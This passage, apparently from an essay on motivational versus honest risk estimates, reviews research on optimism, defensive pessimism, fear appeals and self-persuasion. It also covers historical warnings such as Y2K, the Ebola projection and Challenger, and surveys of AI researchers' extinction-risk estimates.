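| Math test, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 12 points |
| Math test, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 29 points |

In another online math test, the group with low expectations scored about 7 points higher, probably because its members happened to be slightly better at math to begin with.

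Optimism did increase persistence. In one experiment, 310 people searched for the cartoon character Waldo in 12 crowded pictures and could give up on any picture. People told they were skilled at finding him searched for 15.0 minutes on average, compared with 12.4 for those told they were unskilled, a small to medium effect (0.31 standard deviations). The first group spent about 20% more time but found only about 5% more Waldos (5.57 instead of 5.29), a difference that could have been chance. Outsiders had expected a gap of about two Waldos. Given the spread of the scores, the true gap is unlikely to be more than about 0.8, so the experiment practically rules out a benefit as large as outsiders expected.

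These results suggest that an encouraging figure can increase effort somewhat, but that the extra effort may not accomplish much. They don't show that optimism is useless over longer periods. A search for Waldo ends when the pictures run out, but a scientist who persists for an extra year may solve a problem she would otherwise have abandoned.

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offer a theory of why confidence could help people who put too little weight on later rewards when the moment comes to make an effort. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort today and has a 50% chance of earning a reward worth 30 later. The expected reward is 15, so the task is worth doing. But if a person counts later rewards at half their value when the time comes, the 15 feels like 7.5, and she gives up. If she believed the chance of success was 70%,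 the expected reward would feel like 10.5, and she would do the work. Her false belief would leave her 5 units better off on average.

The same belief would hurt her if the true chance were 20%, because she would spend 10 units to gain an expected 6. It would not help someone who already has the discipline to finish. Bénabou and Tirole add that confidence can reduce effort when talent can replace work, as when a gifted student decides she doesn't need to study.

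In this theory, people are motivated by the belief that their effort will succeed, whereas a p(doom) estimates the probability of catastrophe. A safety researcher who hears that the risk is 5% rather than 40% learns nothing about whether her project will work, and she may reasonably conclude that it matters less. Encouraging her in the way Bénabou and Tirole describe would mean raising her estimate of how much her work reduces the risk.

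### Low expectations and fear

Some people seem to work better when they expect the worst. Defensive pessimism is a strategy in which anxious people set low expectations and then think through in detail everything that might go wrong. In two experiments described in Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor's *Defensive pessimism* (1986), low expectations did not impair the performance of people who used the strategy, but interfering with the strategy did.

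*Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation* (Norem, 2008) reviews several later experiments with similar results. Defensive pessimists scored lower when experimenters distracted them before a task than when they worked through the possible outcomes. They also did worse after relaxing, after picturing only good outcomes, and, in two studies, after being put in a better mood. Norem thinks this is because imagining each problem helps them think of something to do about it. For example, an anxious traveler who pictures the airline losing her suitcase packs a second copy of her presentation in her hand luggage.

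Norem, who helped develop the theory, acknowledges that the strategy has costs. Defensive pessimists usually perform about as well as strategic optimists, her term for people who set high expectations and avoid dwelling on what might happen, but the pessimists report more stress. An early study found that the pessimists' college grades had fallen slightly behind the optimists' by the third year. Norem thinks equally anxious people who don't use the strategy would make a fairer comparison, since the optimists had no anxiety to manage.

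At least one attempt to repeat a central finding failed. In an undergraduate thesis at Vanderbilt University, *The Effect of Encouragement on Defensive Pessimism as an Anxiety Amplifier*, Parra (2009) randomly assigned people to receive encouragement or not before they solved sets of anagrams, and encouragement did not disrupt the defensive pessimists' performance. One student project can't overturn a body of research, but it is a reason not to treat the effect as settled.

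If the effect is real, the same encouraging words could help one listener and hinder another, and someone who publishes a single figure can't adjust it for each listener. Defensive pessimism also depends on imagining specific problems. "There is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone" doesn't name a specific problem like the lost suitcase, so a defensive pessimist could do little with it until someone explained how the catastrophe might happen and which steps would make it less likely.

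Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change people's behavior by frightening them, supports this emphasis on having something to do. The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), pools 248 samples with over 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which means about 61% of the people who received the frightening message would score above the average person who did not. The effect was larger when the message also assured people that they could carry out the recommended action and that it would work (0.43, against 0.21 without). It was also larger for one-time actions than for repeated ones.

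Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. That counts against the earlier worked case in which alarm leads to despair, at least for the average listener to a health warning. But Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reached a less encouraging result in 2013. They pooled the few experiments that had measured behavior after varying both the threat and people's confidence that they could act. Threat reliably changed behavior only when that confidence was high.

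Most fear appeals concern things like smoking or vaccination, where the recommended action is clear and benefits the person who takes it. Someone frightened by a p(doom) of 50% has no equivalent to getting vaccinated. They can change careers, give money or write to a politician, but may well doubt that any of these would make a difference, and threat had the least effect when people doubted that acting would help. The experiments also typically made a danger more vivid or stressed its seriousness. They are evidence that fear can motivate people, but an honest speaker can use fear too, and the experiments provide little evidence about what a false probability would add.

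### Coming to believe one's own case

A speaker who picks a figure for its effect presumably knows at first that it differs from their own estimate, but they may not know it for long. For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele ran field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organizers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. The two sides should therefore hold the same views on average until they learn which position they have to defend.

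The researchers questioned the debaters after they had learned which side they would argue but before the debate began. The debaters already found their side's position more appealing, were more confident in it, and gave answers to factual questions that favored it, even though they could earn money for accurate answers. The debate did not make the two sides' views converge, although each side had heard the other's best arguments.

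This is better evidence than most for motivated reasoning about public questions. The debaters were used to arguing both sides of an issue, so one might have expected them to be good at separating their assigned position from their own opinion. The timing suggests that they persuaded themselves while preparing, perhaps through the one-sided search for arguments that Kunda described.

The result suggests that people who state a risk estimate to motivate others may come to sincerely believe a distorted figure. A campaigner who believes the risk is 20% but says 50%, and spends months collecting arguments for 50%, may end up believing something higher than 20%. The same could happen to a company spokesperson whose job is to reassure people. Either would then lack the accurate estimate needed to judge whether the distortion was still worthwhile. However, the experiments measured the effect of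 preparing for a single debate, not of repeating one number for years. Stating a figure without building a case for it may change belief much less.

### Messages about AI risk

In three experiments for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned a total of 10,800 people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. This is some evidence against the charge that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. The experiments measured concern shortly after people read a few headlines, so they don't show whether anyone acted on that concern.

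The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares tested much more intensive persuasion, but its design was much weaker. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people heard Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares matched the before-and-after answers of 89 people, about half the audience.

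The average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterward, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change. People chose among seven ranges instead of giving exact figures, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The paper's summary therefore reports a median of 50% before and 70% after, which makes the change look about three times as large as the rise in the average.

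Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support much of an explanation.

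The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour with people who had come to hear that AI might kill everyone. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that participants may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, although the poll was anonymous. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence of a real change of mind. But someone who wanted to please the speaker could have raised both answers. Another weakness is that the speaker was one of the two people who ran and analyzed the survey. A better design would have given a random half of the audience the second questionnaire before the talk, or sent half of them to a talk on something else.

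Even a genuine shift wouldn't show that higher risk estimates lead people to do more. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterward 96% did. People who put the risk at 50% apparently already wanted action, so raising their estimate by six points could add little support. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone later gave money, changed jobs or contacted a politician.

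### From one person's task to a shared danger

The main difference between an estimate of one's own test score and an estimate of humanity's chances is how much control one has over the outcome. People seem to understand that control affects how much optimism helps. Tenney and colleagues asked 305 people how much a character's outlook would change a 70% chance of success. Participants thought optimism would add about 3 percentage points if the character could influence the outcome, and about half a point otherwise. A member of the public who hears a p(doom) is much closer to having no influence.

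People who face a shared danger also watch each other, like the hermits and trackers in Palacio-Vera's model, whereas the number of Waldos a person finds doesn't depend on anyone else's effort. A frightening estimate could also lead people to work against each other, since one listener may campaign for a pause and another may join a company in the hope that careful people will build the technology first. Counting both as "effort" would hide that conflict.

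The math tests and picture searches in these experiments also took only minutes, and few participants would hear the experimenter's figure disputed in the news. Work on a global danger takes years. In that time, frightened people may get used to the fear or tire of it, and encouraged people may learn that the encouragement was false.

Researchers could close some of this gap without deceiving anyone, because experts' real estimates differ widely. They could tell one randomly chosen group about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% and another about Daniel Kokotajlo's 80%, give both groups the same background on the danger and on what people can do about it, and offer everyone a chance to donate or volunteer. Six months later, they could ask again what people believed and check what they had done, to see whether those given the higher figure were more likely to have kept working on the problem.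 The experiment would not show whether that work had made the catastrophe less likely.

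## What followed past warnings and reassurances

Experiments that last a few minutes can't test a warning that a whole society has years to act on. There are several such warnings in history, but they are hard to learn from. If experts predict a disaster, people prepare, and nothing happens, it can be unclear whether the preparations prevented the disaster or the danger was never large. The better the preparations work, the less anyone can see the need for them, which writers on disaster planning call the preparedness paradox. This leads to the prophet's paradox, in which the person who gave the warning loses credibility.

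In *The last word on Y2K*, Arthur (2000) tells a parable about a German town just before the year 1000. A rumor spreads that the new era will bring rats, and the town hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the town's leaders, ashamed of the scare, call in the preventers to complain to them.

The town could have compared itself with a neighbor that had similar granaries and no rat preventers. If rats overran the neighbor, the money was well spent. If the neighbor had no rats either, the danger was probably small, unless the preventers had cleared the whole district. For the comparison to work, the two towns must also have been equally exposed to rats. The town could also have asked what the preventers had found in their traps.

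### The Y2K bug

Both checks are possible for the computer fault known as Y2K. In the 1960s memory was expensive, and programmers saved it by storing years as two digits. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, gives the example of a person born in 1950. In 1999 a program subtracts 50 from 99 and gets the right age, 49. In 2000 it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. The program might then carry on regardless, fill a database with wrong numbers or stop, and it was nearly impossible to know in advance which. In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" with two-digit years, but concern became widespread only a few years before 2000.

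Edward Yardeni, a chief economist at Deutsche Bank, followed the Year 2000 computer bug more closely than anyone else on Wall Street. When he began studying it, he put the chance of a severe global recession at 30%, and he later raised it to 60%, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. By July 1998 his estimate was 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause*. The software author Ed Yourdon went much further, writing in March 1998 that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities would "resemble Beirut in January 2000" and that the US government would fail. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who quotes Yourdon, expected far milder effects.

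Official forecasts became less alarming as 2000 approached. In 1998 GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, told legislators that the public faced a high risk of severe disruption to critical services. By November 1999 John Koskinen, who coordinated the federal response, was saying that power, telephones and banking would keep working, although "not every system will be fixed" (Office of International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). That month the foreword to Brown and Campbell's Commerce Department report, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), compared the problem to a tangled shoelace on a world-class marathon runner.

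Nobody knows what the repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the closing report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists estimates from $100 billion to $225 billion for the United States, and of $320 billion and $500 billion for the world. Koskinen thought even $320 billion was too high and suggested $200 billion.

### What the repairers found

Y2K was an unusual danger because engineers could test for it in advance by setting a machine's clock forward. At a hearing in June 1998, recorded in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Utilities and the National Power Grid* (1998), Senator Robert Bennett described a test at an oil refinery with 90 systems that used microprocessors. The company had detailed documentation for 70 of them. Twelve of the 70 depended on dates, and four failed. Any one of the four failures would have shut the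 plant down or created a serious safety hazard. At a Midwestern power station, moving the clock forward made a safety system falsely detect a danger and stop the generator. When the engineers tried again three days later, a different part failed.

These faults were real, but Bennett had read about both in the press, and reporters have little reason to write about a plant that passes. Broader figures are more useful. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview with the US government's Office of International Information Programs, Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had examined thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% of those with computer intelligence would have stopped. The county was judging its own work, so it had some reason to find that the work had mattered.

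The result was very different for embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and elevators. They were the basis of the most frightening scenarios because nobody could repair them without replacing the equipment. At Bennett's hearing, the estimate was that 2–5% would fail. The Senate committee reported that testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001% by the last quarter of 1999. Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 to 50 billion, so the forecast fell from at least 600 million failures to at most half a million. It fell because testing showed that the danger had always been smaller than people thought, not because chips had been repaired.

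Some systems failed anyway, as GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) documents. A Defense Department station that processed spy satellite data stopped working and didn't fully recover until January 3. Airport systems that detect dangerous wind shifts failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. Doctors and hospitals sent Medicare at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. The Senate committee's much longer list includes 800 slot machines in Delaware and a security system in an Omaha federal building that froze with the doors open. The committee couldn't verify each item or be sure that Y2K had caused it.

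The share of the federal government's critical systems that were ready had risen from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. These failures therefore happened mostly in places that had prepared, and they can't show what would have happened without that work.

### The places that did little

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) looked at places that had not prepared for the millennium bug. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. In November 1999 a British private-sector group advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks, and the US and Australian governments planned to withdraw nonessential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. By the time midnight reached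 New York, Europe was plainly unharmed. Unprepared schools and small businesses in English-speaking countries reopened with few or no problems.

Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that must never stop and left the rest until something went wrong, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

Defenders of the spending had several replies. Koskinen said that power and telephone systems in many countries still ran on analog equipment with gauges, which did not use dates. Late starters also learned from early ones. American engineers spent about a year testing elevators and found them safe, so nobody else needed to check. In mid-1999 a chemical industry association and the US Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing which systems in a chemical plant were at risk and how to fix them. Software companies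 gave away many of the repairs. The Senate committee added that some countries did a lot of work in the last two months, kept extra staff on hand to run systems manually, or set their computers' clocks back.

Another possibility is that more went wrong abroad than people there admitted. Bennett told the Senate that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. His committee found that 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, had reported no incidents to the international Y2K center even though reliable news services had described some. This could explain missing reports of wrong dates on bills, but a national blackout is much harder to hide.

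Quiggin finds the argument about dependence on computers absurd for a country like Italy, where computers were everywhere. If old code was the danger, countries with older machines should have suffered more. He also doesn't see how free information could have replaced the device-by-device checking that the official account called essential. If it could have, he asks, why didn't Australia also wait and copy the Americans?

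The reply about late starters is better than Quiggin allows. Checking every device was essential only while nobody knew which devices mattered, and the early starters found that out for everyone, just as the preventers in the parable cleared part of the district. This defends the countries that went first, but it also gives a reason for a country like Australia to have spent less, which is much of what Quiggin was arguing.

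Quiggin also argued from experience during 1999. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur that year, because many organizations had already begun their 2000 financial year. No critical system failed, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is a little too confident. If five critical failures had been due in 2000, Gartner's ratio implies about 2.7 in 1999, and there would be roughly a 7% chance of seeing none by luck. The absence of critical failures in 1999 therefore made hundreds in 2000 very unlikely, but a few were still possible. Some of the 1999 evidence also came from systems that people had already repaired.

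The comparison is also limited because, by Quiggin's own description, Italy did repair its critical systems, though not to the standard foreign experts wanted. The contrast is therefore between countries that fixed the most important things and countries that tried to fix everything. It is good evidence that the extra spending bought little, but it hardly shows what would have happened if the world's banks had done nothing.

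Koskinen's case rests mainly on those banks. Their programs had millions of lines of code full of dates, and the largest banks worked on them for years. Writing 25 years later, Quiggin accepts in *Y2K* that the repairs were important and successful for large organizations with critical systems. A software engineer who replied to him recalled finding faults in programs that handled medical tests for millions of patients. On this evidence, the warning was probably right about big financial and administrative systems, wrong about embedded chips, and exaggerated for small businesses.

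A firmer answer would have required a study at the time. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the 17-page report it produced did not compare costs and benefits. The Senate committee judged the spending justified because the risks of inaction had looked "too dire" in 1998 and early 1999. This is a reasonable standard, since a decision can be sensible even if the danger later proves small. But the committee had spent almost two years urging people to prepare, so it was in effect judging its own advice.

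### Whether the officials believed their warnings

Koskinen described both the risk without further work and the overall risk, but gave no percentage for either. He said it had been clear to him two years earlier that if nobody did more than they had already done, "the world as we knew it would end". In the same interview, he said the government forecast no major national failures anywhere, which some people thought too optimistic. He could have sincerely believed both statements, and he openly disagreed with those who said the problem was beyond repair.

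He also acknowledged that publicity in the final months had probably helped by getting more people to focus on the problem, though he could have done without some of the hype. He was crediting, in hindsight, the effect of other people's exaggeration, which doesn't show that he exaggerated himself.

On June 9, 1998, Bennett said there was a 100% chance that the power grid would fail if the date change came the next day, and that 18 months of work might bring this down to 40%, according to ESJ's *Chicken Little Goes To Washington* (1998). That month he also told another committee that he believed the US grid would survive, according to Nextgov's *Senate Y2K czar warns about possible blackouts in Year 2000* (1998). The statements are compatible, since someone who sees a 40% chance of failure can truthfully say he expects success, but an audience would draw very different conclusions from them.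 A utility industry official told Bennett's committee in the same week that the chance of cascading blackouts was "extremely low, but conceivable", CBS News reported.

Bennett said openly that he wanted the hearings to raise awareness, but he also feared that once the public noticed, panic would get in the way of repairs. An estimate meant to motivate people would be higher if the aim were to raise awareness and lower if it were to prevent panic. He never said that either aim had affected his figures.

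Yardeni's numbers are harder to judge. American Banker (1998) reported that in April 1998 he told bankers the likelihood of recession would be "closer to 100%" if the G-8, the group of leading industrial nations, failed to act on Y2K at its May summit, and better than even if it did act. The summit's communiqué mentioned Y2K last of 25 points, and he called the response from global leaders "pathetic". Yet in July he put the likelihood at 70%. Perhaps he counted the mention as some action, or had seen progress elsewhere. But if he had meant the April figure literally, his July estimate should have been nearer 100%, so it looks as if he stated the April figure partly to put pressure on the summit.

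Yardeni never said that he had exaggerated his Y2K recession forecast to motivate people. He accepted the label "alarmist" and hoped that a crash program would reduce the damage. On January 3, 2000, he was ready to say "I was wrong" if the next few days stayed calm, according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely*, although he could easily have claimed that his warnings had saved the economy. Yourdon was probably sincere too, since he had left New York for rural New Mexico, a move he was unlikely to make over a prediction he didn't believe. Yourdon softened his predictions in October 1999.

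Quiggin's explanation for the high estimates doesn't require anyone to have been insincere. An official who recommended fixing things as they broke would get little credit for saving money but a great deal of blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if something failed. Recommending that everything be repaired carried no such risk, because a quiet January would look like success. People who work under such incentives for years can come to believe sincerely that the danger is large, and because of the preparedness paradox, they then don't see the evidence that might have corrected them.

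### The Ebola projection

In September 2014, as Ebola spread through West Africa, a team led by Martin Meltzer at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected how many cases Liberia and Sierra Leone would have. The team wrote that there would be about 550,000 reported cases by January 20, 2015 if there were no further interventions and people did not change their behavior. It believed that official counts missed more than half of all patients, so it multiplied this figure by 2.5 and got 1.4 million cases.

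The two countries had reported about 19,000 cases by that date. News stories often compared such reported counts with 1.4 million, which was a corrected figure. Even when the projection and the count are measured the same way, the projection was about 30 times too high.

But in the same report's second scenario, the epidemic would be almost over by January 20 if, by late December, burials were safe and about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone. Each month's delay in reaching that level would roughly triple the peak number of new cases a day. New cases were falling in both countries by January, though the epidemic did not end until 2016.

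The CDC's report projected 1.4 million cases if there was no response, but the agency's director, Tom Frieden, told reporters when it came out that he expected far fewer. His gut feeling was that the efforts already under way would prevent the worst case. Officials later defended the projection partly by saying that it had shown governments the consequences of delay and helped bring aid sooner. A defense like that usually suggests that an estimate was meant to motivate. But the report printed the no-response condition beside the number, and the model was public, so anyone could check whether the figure followed from the assumptions. The condition was left out mainly in headlines.

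The projection's weak point was its assumption that people would not change their behavior. Families who see neighbors die after washing a body at a funeral tend to stop washing bodies, even if no one publishes a projection. In Liberia new cases were falling by October, before most of the foreign-built treatment units had opened. The US military built 11 units there, which treated only 28 Ebola patients in total. Local burial teams, existing clinics and frightened people taking sensible precautions probably accounted for most of the early decline, so the projection probably contributed little to Liberia's recovery. It may have helped more in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked later and foreign help had time to arrive.

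### A reassurance before Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

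Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' number and did not decide between them. They might have been assuring the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, which would make their estimate motivational. Or they might have sincerely believed the number, which he thought would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their own engineers.

At a meeting, Feynman asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of the shuttle's main engines. The engineers answered around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. This is slight evidence that he believed his figure, because he gave it in front of people who knew the engines, where a deliberate understatement would have been embarrassing. Feynman also noticed officials arguing that because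 the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Someone who confuses the two can hold a distorted belief without intending to deceive.

NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, in 135 flights before the fleet retired in 2011, or about 1 flight in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. The actual risk varied, since NASA redesigned the boosters after the first accident. In 2011, NASA analysts estimated that the risk on the earliest flights had been roughly 1 in 10, so the engineers had been too optimistic as well.

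The low figure affected people outside NASA. Feynman thought it had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner, and one of the dead was a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. A false reassurance is easier to expose than a false alarm because a disaster leaves clearer evidence than a quiet year, but that evidence comes too late to prevent the disaster.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying because cold weather could stiffen the rubber seals. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. A seal failed during the launch the next day, and the crew died.

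### Whether forecasters underrate people's reactions

Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters tend to make the opposite mistake from the booster engineers' managers. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he claims that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. His examples include Marx's prediction of revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and Y2K.

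Schubert suggests that one cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. Another is that people slide between forecasting the overall risk and warning of the risk if nobody responds. Like Levmore, he suspects that an unconditional forecast of disaster moves people more than a warning of what will happen if nobody acts, since everyone knows that somebody will act. He thinks this may be why people make unconditional forecasts.

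If Schubert is right, people who worry about human extinction may be somewhat too pessimistic. But he says they have thought about the question for a long time and may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also warns against relaxing, because optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) fits the claim better than Y2K does. Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs". Farmers grew more food, distribution improved, and the famines he described did not happen. Ehrlich later suggested that his predictions might have helped produce the solution, according to *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*. But he had originally said that acting would not be enough, which counts against that defense.

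Y2K is a doubtful example of a prediction that failed because forecasters underestimated people's response. The official forecasters allowed for that response, and much of the feared damage from embedded chips was never going to happen. Overestimating a hazard can produce the same failed prediction as underestimating the response, so telling which happened requires evidence about the hazard itself, such as tests of the chips.

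The larger difficulty is how Schubert chose his cases. One reader answered with the First World War, the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008, in which people did sleepwalk. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, only that it happens as often as people think. A handful of memorable examples can't establish how often it happens, in either direction. Famous failed prophecies make good stories, but when people ignore a warning that comes true, history books tend to record the disaster rather than the forecast. Another reader proposed checking how a representative sample of warnings turned out, and noted how hard this would be. The sample would have to include obscure warnings, and someone would have to establish what response each forecaster assumed, which most never stated.

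In a later addition, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the danger arrives too fast, people can't clearly see it coming, it seems less pressing than other concerns, countries are in conflict or each hopes the others will deal with it, or the problem is technically harder than it looked. Y2K met almost none of these conditions, because it had a fixed date and a known fault, and every computer had an owner. Schubert says very advanced AI may be a danger that people can't clearly see coming. Someone who expects the world to handle AI as it handled Y2K would have to explain why rivalry between countries and the difficulty of seeing the danger coming won't matter.

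### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Exaggerated warnings do harm if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, though the speaker may not live to see it. The best evidence comes from weather, where warnings are frequent and researchers can count deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes in areas with many recent false alarms and areas with few. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. They adjusted for storm strength and local population, but areas with many false alarms could differ in other ways.

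Other studies find less effect from false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996, the first of which had prompted evacuations in places it then missed. That false alarm had little bearing on who left for the second storm. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed over 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where most tornado warnings are false alarms, and found that people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Their impressions of the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. However, what people say they would do is weaker evidence than deaths, and people might react to past false alarms even if they can't estimate how many there were.

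People may resent a false warning about Y2K or AI much more than a false weather warning, because responding to it means spending billions of dollars or changing the law, rather than sheltering in the basement for an hour or leaving home for a few days. They also get far fewer chances to learn how reliable the source is, so it is risky to assume that the milder findings about weather warnings apply to Y2K or AI.

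Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested whether lowering the false-alarm rate or stating the probability of freezing would improve people's response to warnings. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Salting cost money, but ice on untreated roads cost more. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and cutting the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants who were also told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions, even though the probability made it clear that the alarm might be false.

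## What surveys of AI researchers can and cannot show

A single person's risk figure may reflect what that person wants to happen as much as what they believe. Surveying thousands of people seems to avoid this problem, because no one respondent's motives should matter much. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run such surveys among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results of the most recent published round, from 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". People usually quote the figure from the previous round, in October 2023, when the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad.

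The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and the mean is their average. Motivational estimates affect the two quite differently.

### How far false answers can move an average

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, the median honest answer is 5%. A hundred of them believe the risk is 10% but write 50%, hoping that a frightening result will make governments act. Each adds 40 points to the total, so the mean rises by 100 × 40 / 1,000 = 4 percentage points. The median stays at 5% because their honest answers were already above it.

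Now suppose instead that a hundred people who believe 2% write 20%. They might well do this, since a 2% chance of extinction is terrible and they may doubt that anyone will act on it. The mean rises by only 1.8 points. But these people have moved from the lower half of the answers to the upper half, so the median rises to about the 60th percentile of the honest answers, which might be 7% or 10%. Exaggeration therefore raises the mean whoever does it, but it can raise the median only when it comes from people who were less worried.

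Some people have reasons to understate the risk. Jacob Coxon said senior people at Anthropic do so to sound sensible. Suppose that, alongside the hundred who turn 10% into 50%, another hundred believe 45% and write 5%. They lower the mean by 4 points, which cancels the exaggeration, and the median is still 5%, even though a fifth of the answers are now false. The share of people giving 10% or more has dropped by ten percentage points, but nobody could notice the drop without knowing the honest answers. A reasonable-looking survey average is therefore not evidence that the respondents were candid.

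A single respondent also has little influence on a survey's result. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the survey's main question about extinction, and one person changing 10% to 50% would have raised the mean by 0.03 percentage points. Someone who exaggerates strategically would have little reason to do so there, especially when a single interview with the head of an AI company can reach millions of people. Anonymous surveys are therefore probably less distorted by exaggeration than public statements are, unless people exaggerate just for the satisfaction of making a point.

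### Where the 5% comes from

For the 2023 survey round reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people answered. Almost all answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. For the overall-impact question, respondents had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was one of three questions, chosen at random for each person, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

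| Question | People answering | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. If worried researchers exaggerate, the mean is less reliable than the median.

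Researchers' answers varied very widely, and 5% was the middle one. The questions covered extinction but also outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose control of their future, and Grace concedes that many respondents may have had something other than extinction in mind. Newspapers were therefore wrong to report that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

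The median also differed between two wordings of the question. It was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general and 10% for extinction from losing control of AI, even though the second is only one way the first could happen and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the share who gave 10% or more was 47% on the general question and 51% on the loss-of-control question, a difference that could easily be chance. Because people answer in round numbers, a difference that small can move the median from 5% to 10%. About 40 more answers of 10% or more, out of 1,321, would have raised the general median to 10%, and about seven fewer would have pulled the loss-of-control median below 10%.

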